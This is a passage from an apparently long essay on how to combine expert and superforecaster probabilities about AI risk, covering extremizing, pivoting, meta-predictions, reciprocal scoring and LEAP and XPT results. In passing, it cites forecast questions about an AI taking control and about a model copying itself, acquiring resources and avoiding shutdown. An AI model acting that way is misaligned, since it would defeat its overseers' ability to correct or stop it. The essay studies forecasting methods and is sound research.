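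People with more experience got higher ratings from their colleagues in every workshop. Publications and qualifications mattered less consistently. Participants also rated themselves much as others rated them, with an overall correlation of 0.85, even in workshops where most of them had only just met. But the ratings were a poor guide to who would be accurate:

| Workshop | People | Self-rating and peer rating | Peer rating and accuracy after discussion |
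|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and plant biosecurity, quarantine | 21 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The last two columns show correlations. A positive number in the final column means that people with better reputations were more accurate. None of the correlations with accuracy was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the accurate experts is to test them.

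The data do not rule out a weak link between reputation and accuracy. In a workshop of 20 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and a score on five to ten questions is a noisy measure of ability. The six correlations average 0.18 when weighted by the number of people. If that were the true figure, reputation would account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy, which is too little to justify large differences in weight.

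Discussion helped more than relying on reputation did. It improved average accuracy in every workshop, and in all but the risk analysis workshop, the group's average answer afterwards was about as good as the best-regarded person's or better. Several of the most experienced frog biologists improved a lot after discussion. They may have known more all along but misunderstood some of the questions.

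Other studies of reputation had similar results. Colson and Cooke report that Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang weighted experts by scientific citations and found that the pooled forecasts could have "unacceptably low" calibration. Aspinall and Cooke found that experts' rankings of one another did not match their performance well.

All of these results come from fields other than AI, and citations may be an even worse guide in AI. Someone who runs the training of a company's newest model may be unable to publish anything about it, so weights based on citations could favour university researchers over the people with the most current information.

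These studies also mostly compare specialists with one another. Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than lay people do. So it can make sense to require everyone on a panel to know something about AI, even if there is little reason to give a professor twice the weight of a doctoral student.

### Knowing a subject and stating probabilities

Even if organisers can identify the people who know most about AI, those people may be bad at turning what they know into probabilities. Suppose Farah, an AI researcher, and George, a generalist, answer the same questions. Farah sorts the events into two equal groups and gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%, but the events in those groups happen 75% and 25% of the time. George sorts the events less well, into groups that happen 70% and 30% of the time, but gives those same probabilities. George does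 better, with an average Brier score of 0.210 to Farah's 0.245 (lower is better).

Farah still knows more than George. If the organisers replaced her 99% and 1% with 75% and 25%, her score would improve to 0.188 and she would beat him. If they gave her less weight because of her poor score, they would lose some of her knowledge. Her expertise is a reason to give her more weight, but that would also increase the effect of her overconfidence. Correcting her probabilities would be better, but the organisers can do that only if they have a record of how her earlier forecasts turned out.

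Most panels of specialists probably include at least one expert whose judgments need little correction. In the studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, about four in five panels had at least one expert with a calibration score above 0.05, and about two-thirds had two or more. But qualifications do not show which experts these are.

Experience improves judgment most when feedback is quick and clear. Burgman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who find out within days whether they were right. AI researchers get quick feedback on whether a training method works, but wait years to find out whether a ten-year forecast was right.

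Even forecasts for the coming year can go wrong quickly. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the difficulty of the software tasks that the best AI model could complete about half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to more than about 40. By early March, METR's estimate for the best model had risen from about five hours to about 12. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it did not prove her wrong. But Cotra knew the benchmark and its history well, and within two months she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

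### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

The best-known evidence against giving experts extra weight is the claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could use classified information. Somebody leaked the figure to the newspaper columnist David Ignatius, and the intelligence agencies never denied it. But much of the information about the analysts' forecasts is still classified, so outsiders can't examine the comparison properly.

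As explained earlier, the Good Judgment Project group that beat the analysts included more than the project's superforecasters. The project also combined its forecasts differently from the analysts, who used an internal prediction market. Such markets work best with many active traders, but secrecy rules limit who can join a classified one.

In the project's final season, the full algorithm with teams of superforecasters scored about 10% better than a prediction market of superforecasters, which gives a rough idea of how much the method of combining forecasts matters. The difference could have been larger for the analysts if their market had few traders. A substantial part of the 30% may therefore have come from how the forecasts were combined.

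The analysts may also not have been experts on the questions they forecast. Intelligence analysts specialise, but the tournament covered many subjects, so a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have forecast the price of the rouble. Participants chose which questions to answer, and some may have used the market as a break from their own subject. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many of the forecasts came from people who worked on the topic.

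This weakens the case for generalists, but it doesn't show that specialists would have done better. It also leaves very little good evidence on either side, because a fair test needs recognised specialists answering questions in their own field and the same pooling method for both groups.

The XPT came closer to that design for AI, although it is unclear how much more its experts knew than its superforecasters. One participating superforecaster saw little evidence that either group knew much about AI that he didn't already know. Many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look at it closely enough to understand why he disagreed. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on at least one early question, about the cost of training the largest AI models.

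### Using knowledge of AI where it applies

Forecasting a catastrophe takes more than knowledge of AI. An AI system that tried to take control would have to overcome governments and armies, and a machine-learning researcher may know no more about those than a good generalist. Colson and Cooke cite the view that nobody may have predictive expertise when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour.

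One solution is to split the question into steps and choose whose answer to use for each. Suppose an AI researcher gives a 50% chance that companies will build AI capable of a takeover by 2050, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do, which makes 20% overall. A generalist gives 10% and 2%, or 0.2% overall. Their overall forecasts average 10.1%. If the organisers instead use the researcher's answer for the first step and the generalist's for the second, the result is 1%.

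This avoids the inconsistency in Dietrich and List's theorem, because the probability of the second step is conditional on the first, so any answer to one is consistent with any answer to the other. The organisers still have to decide who knows more about each step. That would be difficult in this example, because the chance of a catastrophe depends partly on what the AI could do, which is a question for the researcher as well as the generalist.

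## The case for inferring knowledge from the answers

Organisers may not need to know who the forecasters are or how well they have done before, because the answers can contain clues to what each forecaster knows. The simplest method, extremizing, uses only the probabilities. In other methods, forecasters also predict what the others will answer, and researchers call this estimate a meta-prediction.

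Forecasters can stay anonymous under all of these methods, and the pools treat them as exchangeable.

### Why averages are too cautious

Suppose two forecasters start out thinking that an event is as likely as not. Each then finds a piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 70%, and the two pieces are unrelated. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who had seen both would give odds of 49 to 9, or 84.5%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%, which is too low given the combined evidence, even though each forecaster is right to say 70% based on their own.

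Extremizing corrects for this by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor a:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a × average of ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

With a = 2, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 84.5%, which is exactly right for these two people. If n forecasters all started from even odds and had entirely separate evidence, the right factor would be n. A factor of 1, which leaves the pooled forecast unchanged, would be right if they had all seen the same evidence. Most panels are somewhere in between.

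Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that forecasters who hold back in this way are not making a mistake. They know they have seen only some of the evidence, and they may be perfectly calibrated. The average of their forecasts draws on more evidence than any one of them had, but it is no more confident than they were.

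The other reason for extremizing is random error near the ends of the scale. If the evidence justifies 99%, a forecaster can be at most one point too high but dozens of points too low, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median avoids this problem if errors in both directions are equally common, but it still needs extremizing to allow for missing evidence.

Baron and colleagues tested these ideas on 80 yes-or-no questions from the Good Judgment Project's first year. Forecasters had rated their own expertise on each question, and the researchers split them into a more expert and a less expert half. They then looked for the value of a that gave each pool the best Brier score (lower is better):

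| Forecasters | Pool | Best a | Score before extremizing | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits the theory. People who thought they knew less made more cautious forecasts, so their pools needed more extremizing, and the medians needed less than the means. The more expert half scored better before extremizing but worse afterwards, so much of the less expert half's initial disadvantage may have been caution that a formula could remove. But the researchers chose the value of a using the same questions they scored, so all the scores in the last column are somewhat too favorable.

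Other work on geopolitical forecasts also favours extremizing. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a pool with one adjustable parameter on forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 experts. The pool outperformed several widely used methods. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014), correcting each person's forecasts and then averaging the log-odds gave a 26.7% better Brier score than a simple average.

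*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) doesn't support inferring knowledge from the answers, although it found that a weighted average, extremized with a = 1.5, outperformed several machine-learning models on 694,442 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. It measured accuracy by how well each method ranked events that happened above events that didn't. Extremizing all the pooled forecasts by the same factor never changes their order, so it can't have contributed to that result. The weighted average also used forecasters' past scores and how often they updated.

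Extremizing also helps AI forecasters, though partly for a different reason. According to *AIA Forecaster*, language models hedge and may give 60% when the evidence justifies 85%. Averaging ten runs of the paper's system gave a Brier score of 0.1140. Multiplying the average log-odds by √3 (about 1.73), a factor proposed by Neyman and Roughgarden, improved the score to 0.1085. A similar factor, 1.72, worked best for human superforecasters on the same benchmark.

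### When extremizing does harm

Suppose every member of a panel has read the same report and concludes from it that an event has an 80% chance. If they are right, the pooled forecast should stay at 80%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Extremizing it with a = 2.5 gives 97% and worsens the expected score to 0.19, because the formula treats their agreement as many separate pieces of evidence when they all relied on one report.

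This could easily happen with AI, because forecasters read many of the same papers and benchmark results. Discussion increases the overlap. In a three-round Delphi study, panellists see one another's reasons between rounds, so the second and third rounds should need less extremizing than the first.

Overconfident forecasters need the opposite correction. Baron and colleagues found that the best a was below 1 in some data sets, presumably because people's forecasts were much too extreme. An a below 1 pulls the pooled forecast towards 50%. Most of the experts in Colson and Cooke's studies were badly calibrated, so organisers can't assume that a panel of specialists is too cautious.

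The formula also moves the pool away from 50%, which makes sense only if forecasters started from about 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) describe extremizing as moving an average away from the marginal mean, which for a yes-or-no event is its base rate. Using 50% instead of the base rate can reverse the direction of the correction. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and two forecasters each find separate evidence that raises their estimate to 20%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would say 36%, but extremizing away from 50% with a = 2 lowers the pooled estimate from 20% to 6%.

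There is no agreed base rate for a catastrophe caused by AI. Saeri and colleagues' panel put the mean probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%. Extremizing with a = 2.5 lowers that to 3.8%. But if the panellists had started from about 5% and each had separate reasons for worrying more, their combined evidence would justify a figure above 21.5%. I don't think anybody should extremize such a number without an argument about where the forecasters started.

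There is also no safe default for the extremizing factor, a. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that extremizing gives analysts an extra parameter to choose. In the panel of five (2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%), the logarithmic pool is 11.9%, but it falls to 4.7% with a = 1.5 and to 0.7% with a = 2.5. Past questions can help to set the factor, but it may not carry over to new ones. *AIA Forecaster* tested a related correction fitted to a different set of questions and got about half the improvement that a fixed factor of √3 gave.

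Without past questions, organisers need another way to find out how much evidence the forecasters share. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) shows that if two experts' evidence can overlap in any way, no pooling rule has a better worst case than always answering 50%. Meta-predictions are one source of information about this overlap.

### The surprisingly popular answer

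In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who said no probably knew that. Giving more weight to confident people didn't help, because the two sides were about equally confident.

But people who said yes expected almost everybody to agree with them, while people who said no expected to be in the minority. As a result, "no" got more votes than the group had predicted. The researchers' rule is to choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

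They use an idealised example to show why votes and confidence are not enough. The voters in it reason perfectly, and two questions with different correct answers produce the same votes and the same confidence:

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Voted yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
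| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

In the example, everyone knows that 95% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% if it weren't. For Columbia, the figures are 67% and 17%. Voters don't know whether either city is the capital, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between the two figures for that city. The actual yes vote is 67% for both cities, which is below the prediction for Philadelphia, which isn't the capital, and above the prediction for Columbia, which is.

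Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks, and photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge.

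The artworks are the closest parallel to forecasts of unusual events. Art professionals all know that most works sell for less than $30,000, so they lean towards a low price, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once per person. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. Forecasters who all believe that dramatic changes are rare could outvote a better-informed minority in the same way.

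However, nobody knows what AI will do by 2050, whereas some people already know a state capital. Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule is limited by the evidence people have, and that the answer best supported by that evidence may be wrong. They suggest wording questions to reflect this, for example by asking whether something is more likely than not given current evidence. The rule also gives only a yes or a no, but panels on AI risk usually need a probability.

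### Pivoting

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, developed a version for numbers, which they call pivoting. Each person gives a forecast and a prediction of everyone else's average forecast. If f is the average forecast and g is the average meta-prediction, the simplest version, the minimal pivot, is:

P = f + (f − g)

If a panel's forecasts average 40% (f) and its members expected an average of 30% (g), the combined forecast is 50%. Shared evidence affects both f and g, but private evidence affects f more, so the gap between them indicates whether the private evidence supports a higher or lower forecast.

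To see why that works, suppose a coin lands on heads 60% of the time, but nobody on a large panel knows this. All the panellists see the same run of flips, 30% of them heads. Half the panellists also each see a different private run of the same length, and these private runs average 60% heads.

Panellists without a private run say 30% and expect the others to average 30%. Those with one give equal weight to both runs and say 45% on average. They realise that half the panel has seen only the shared run, so they expect the others to average about 34%. Over the whole panel, f is 37.5% and g is 31.9%:

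| Estimate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | f | 37.5% |
| Minimal pivot | f + (f − g) | 43.1% |
| Neutral pivot | f + 2(f − g) | 48.8% |
| Optimal pivot | f + 4(f − g) | 60.0% |

The plain average is too low because the one shared run gets three-quarters of the weight. The optimal pivot recovers the truth exactly, but its multiplier depends on the share of panellists who have private evidence and the weight they give to that evidence, which organisers seldom know. Here both are a half, so the multiplier is 1/(½ × ½), or 4.

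Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, therefore asked how large a multiplier organisers can use without knowing either share. He proved that in large crowds of this kind, any multiplier from 0 to 2 gives an expected squared error no higher than the plain average's, whatever the two shares are. This guarantee fails above 2. He recommends the neutral pivot, which uses a multiplier of 2.

Rilling compared the methods on twelve data sets, three of them from Palley and Soll's coin-flipping experiments. The neutral pivot was more accurate than the plain average in all twelve and was the most accurate of the seven methods in eight. In the coin experiment most like the example above, the typical error fell from 12.8 percentage points with the plain average to 10.7 with the minimal pivot and 9.4 with the neutral pivot. The error fell from 7.5 to about 5.3 with either pivot when everyone had private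 evidence, but only from 9.3 to 8.5 when all the better-informed people saw the same extra flips.

Only two of the twelve data sets consisted of forecasts of future events, the winners of college basketball games. On these, the neutral pivot did only slightly better than the plain average. Converted to Brier scores, the improvement was from 0.190 to 0.179 in one round of the tournament and from 0.188 to 0.186 in the other. Basketball fans have access to the same statistics, so perhaps few of them had private evidence. Panels on AI may include people with more of it, such as company staff, but nobody seems to have tested the neutral pivot on such a panel.

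Pivoting is also poorly suited to very small probabilities. Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most when a coin's true chance of heads was near 50%, and less when it was near 0 or 100%. The formula can even produce a negative probability. If forecasters put the chance of extinction at 3% on average but expect the others to average 8%, the minimal pivot is −2%. An analyst can replace that with 0, as Rilling did with impossible results, but a forecast of exactly 0 is hardly credible.

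### Finding hidden experts

Pivoting adjusts the pooled forecast without identifying which forecasters know more. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, use the same two answers to give forecasters unequal weights. Each forecaster's weight is proportional to the distance between their own forecast and their meta-prediction. Forecasters with strong private evidence get more weight because they expect to disagree with the rest, while those with no private evidence have no reason to expect disagreement and get little weight.

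Suppose the panel of five gives these answers:

| Own forecast | Expected average of the others | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 8 | 14% |
| 5% | 10% | 5 | 9% |
| 10% | 12% | 2 | 4% |
| 20% | 18% | 2 | 4% |
| 60% | 20% | 40 | 70% |

The weighted pool is 44%, compared with 19% for the plain average, 25% for the minimal pivot and 30% for the neutral pivot. If the last forecaster had instead expected the others to average 55%, that forecaster's weight would have dropped to 23% and the pool to 18%. The method therefore gives extra weight only to dissenters who know that they are dissenting.

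The researchers had 459 people judge 500 true-or-false science statements from American school lessons, at five levels of difficulty. Each person gave a probability and a meta-prediction for 100 of the statements. A perfect forecast scored 100, and each point was worth 0.01 on the Brier scale. After extremizing, the weighted pool beat the plain average by 6.6 points, the minimal pivot by 4.2, and an extremized minimal pivot by 3.4. It came first at every level of difficulty except the easiest, where most people know the answer and there are few hidden experts to find.

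The same researchers continued this work in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022), on questions that organisers ask only once. They again used state capitals and science statements, but this time had probabilities as well as votes for the capitals.

This method is ideal for schoolbook facts, because people who know such a fact have good reason to be confident and can guess that many others don't know it. But in forecasts about AI, someone with a mistaken theory may also know that most people reject it. If an engineer who has seen unpublished results and someone who has misread the published research both say 60% and expect the others to say 20%, the method would give them the same weight.

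Evidence from forecasting tournaments suggests that this is a real risk. Martin cites a review by Atanasov and Himmelstein that ranked past accuracy as the best sign of a good forecaster. Measures that compare people's answers, such as how close someone is to the consensus, came second, ahead of how often they update, their intelligence and their subject knowledge. The answers therefore do contain information about skill, but people close to the consensus tend to be the better forecasters, and the hidden-expert method often favours people far from it.

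The two findings are compatible. Many forecasters who are far from the consensus don't realise they are, because they have misunderstood the question or missed the news, and the method gives them little weight. But the method can't distinguish well-informed dissenters from stubborn ones. Martin notes that a divergent forecast deserves more weight when the forecaster is otherwise accurate. Organisers need a record of each forecaster's accuracy to judge this.

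Prelec and colleagues warn that forecasters could also cheat, by predicting less support for an option than they really expect in order to help it win. In pivoting, the damage depends on the size of the panel. In a panel of 50, a forecaster who understates their meta-prediction by 40 points raises the neutral pivot by 1.6 points. The hidden-expert method is more vulnerable because a false meta-prediction increases the cheating forecaster's own weight. One defence is to score the meta-predictions for accuracy, which organisers can do as soon as everyone has answered.

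### Scoring forecasters against one another

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question about 2100 if nobody will score their answers until then. In 2021 Ezra Karger and co-authors proposed that meta-predictions could also solve this problem, because organisers can score them straight away. Their method, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say.

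Organisers recruit two groups and keep them apart. Everyone answers the same question, and each person's score is the squared distance between their answer and the other group's median. If the other group's median is 6%, someone who said 5% scores 0.0001 and someone who said 20% scores 0.0196, which is worse.

The hope is that forecasters can best predict a careful group's answers by being careful themselves. A forecaster who can't contact the other group has to work out which answer the evidence supports and expect the others to do the same. Since everyone's score depends on this, both groups have a reason to look for evidence.

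The obvious objection is that the method rewards conformity. In the earlier example, the insider believes the probability is 50% and outsiders say 4%. If the other group consists of outsiders, the insider receives a penalty of 0.21 for honestly answering 50% and none for answering 4%. The insider therefore scores best by hiding the information the organisers most want. The two groups could also converge on something other than the evidence, such as the median of the last published survey.

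Defenders can reply that organisers can ask for both a scored meta-prediction and an unscored personal probability. The insider can then predict that others will say 4% and give 50% as their own probability without losing any score. Predicting others well also seems to be a sign of knowledge. In several experiments, averaging only the people with the best meta-predictions was more accurate than a majority vote or a plain average of everyone. Those experiments used questions with known answers, though, so they don't show that the same people would be right about the distant future.

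The reply works for evidence that any diligent group could find, but not for confidential evidence, because asking for an unscored personal probability removes the incentive that reciprocal scoring was meant to provide. The organisers also have to decide which group counts as skilled. That choice would have mattered in the XPT, where experts and superforecasters ended up with very different forecasts of extinction risk.

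### The LEAP question about other panellists

A meta-prediction is easy to mistake for a probability. In 2025, the first wave of the LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, do years of research in days or weeks, and outperform any human software engineer. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to reality.

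The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these answers as probabilities, writing that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

Readers pointed out two mistakes. The first was treating the closest match as a scenario that had come true. Panellists might choose the rapid scenario over the others even if AI did only half of the things in it. The second was treating a share of votes as a probability. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote could easily have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

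Two panellists could both answer 23% for different reasons. One might be sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and so see almost no chance that a majority will choose it. The other might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody does. The second panellist's answer is therefore also their probability that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

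By late November the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Nobody can convert that figure into a probability, because the survey did not ask how likely each scenario was or how much the vote might vary.

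## The case for reporting groups separately

The methods described so far all produce a single probability, but some researchers publish one for each group instead. The case for this is strongest when well-informed groups disagree by a factor of a hundred or more, because a combined probability may then match nobody's belief and depend mostly on the formula used to calculate it.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why participants in the XPT had disagreed so much about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that at the end of the study, the median member of the concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction,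 or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

Pooling the two medians can give almost anything in between:

| Weight on the concerned group | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

With equal weights, the linear pool is 84 times the sceptics' figure, while the logarithmic pool is less than a tenth of the concerned group's. The median of all 22 forecasts would be 2.2%, which no participant gave. It is halfway between the highest forecast among the sceptics (2%) and the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%).

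Equal weights also have no special justification here, because the groups were the same size only by the researchers' design.

### How the adversarial collaboration worked

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had argued their case well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, recommended some of them.

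The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read arguments for taking AI risk seriously, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists. Both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views.

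Their forecasts hardly converged. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups persuaded each other even less than these small changes suggest. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

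The groups do not seem to disagree mainly because they misunderstand each other. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and each group's summary of the other's arguments largely matched the other group's own. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks.

This outcome is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in similar projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

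### What the two groups disagreed about

Although their headline forecasts differed, the groups had similar expectations about AI's capabilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

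The sceptics thought that killing everyone would be difficult even for a very capable AI, and they were more confident that society would respond well. Some of the disagreement came from beliefs that weren't specific to AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

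Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Most would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group's median probability for this was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. For a typical pair with one member from each group, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

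Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone whose forecast is now 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of raising it to 1% by 2030, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if two sides could expect the answer to a single question to remove most of a large disagreement, they would probably disagree less already.

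The groups also had different cruxes, and each group's forecast depended partly on the views of its own peers. The concerned group's median forecast would fall to 6% if highly respected researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, changed their minds about the risk. The same change would leave the sceptics' median at 0.1%. The sceptics' median would rise to 1% if superforecasters as a group changed their minds.

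A pooled forecast of 10.1% would hide all of this. It would also hide how much the disagreement depended on the question:

| Question | Concerned | Sceptical | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 35.0% | 34.8% |

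The case for reporting groups separately is weaker when their forecasts are closer. In the last row, which covers severe harms that include extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being, the two pools are almost identical, so publishing one number would lose little information.

### How LEAP separates disagreement from uncertainty

LEAP routinely reports groups separately. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. They publish each group's median and also compare computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. When the probabilities of several scenarios must add up to 100%, they use means, because medians may not add up.

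A median shows neither how much the members of a group disagree nor how unsure each of them is. LEAP measures both on questions about quantities, such as the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI. Experts usually give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for each quantity. Murphy and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers, average the distributions, and split the variance of the result into two parts:

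total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The first part is uncertainty within each person and the second is disagreement between people. Suppose Hana and Ivan forecast the share of work hours. The table shows three possible pairs of forecasts, each with a mean and a standard deviation in percentage points:

| Hana | Ivan | Uncertainty within each person | Disagreement between them | Total variance |
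|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ± 10 | 30 ± 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 18 ± 14 | 22 ± 14 | 196 | 4 | 200 |
| 6 ± 2 | 34 ± 2 | 4 | 196 | 200 |

In the first row, each person's own variance is 10², or 100. Their means are each 10 points from the average of 20, so the variance between them is also 100. All three pairs have the same pooled mean and total variance, but they should be reported differently. In the second row, a pooled forecast of 20%, give or take 14 points, describes both people quite well. In the third, Hana and Ivan would both consider 20% very unlikely, so a reader needs to know that there are two opinions.

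LEAP's experts were closest to the first row. Across all the questions where the variance could be split, each expert's own uncertainty made up 49% of the total and disagreement between experts made up 51%. For work hours in 2030, where the median forecast was 18%, the shares were 53% and 47%. Disagreement made up a larger share, 59%, when experts forecast what portion of new drug sales in 2030 would come from drugs discovered with AI.

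The averaged distribution helps describe the range of opinion, but it may not be the best forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that averaging well-calibrated distributions produces a miscalibrated one.

The split is also a poor measure of disagreement about rare events. For a yes-or-no event, a forecast of p has a variance of p(1 − p). With forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, only 11% of the total variance is attributed to disagreement, although one forecast is 167 times the other. Most of the variance comes from the uncertainty of the person who says 20%. For catastrophes, organisers should publish each group's probability.

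### Choosing which groups to report

Separate reporting helps only if the groups match where forecasters disagree. LEAP found few significant differences between types of expert, and superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts. The public expected slower progress on most questions, and the public's median forecast for work hours was 10%.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a survey of academic economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median member of every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, and differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within each one. Reporting only the five medians could give readers the false impression that everybody agrees.

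Karger and colleagues learned more by asking people to forecast the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The answers showed that experts' long-run disagreement came mainly from what they thought very capable AI would do to the economy, not from how soon they expected it. Reporting the forecasts by job title would not have revealed this. Organisers can also group people by their answers, as the adversarial collaboration did, but those groups disagree by design, so the size of the gap between them does not show how divided experts are in general.

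### LEAP's risk forecasts of June 2026

Pooling forecasts can hide differences between groups. In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated how likely it was that by the end of 2050 AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

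The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts, although in the XPT they had given much lower probabilities of extinction. They probably expect serious accidents and attacks but doubt that these would grow into something that kills everyone. Someone who knew only the XPT result might have concluded instead that they dismiss the dangers of AI. An average of the three medians, 56%, would hide which of the two groups was more pessimistic and how far both were from the public.

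Experts and superforecasters also agreed about timing. Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

The same survey separated forecasts by scenario. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, the median expert's answers were:

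| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

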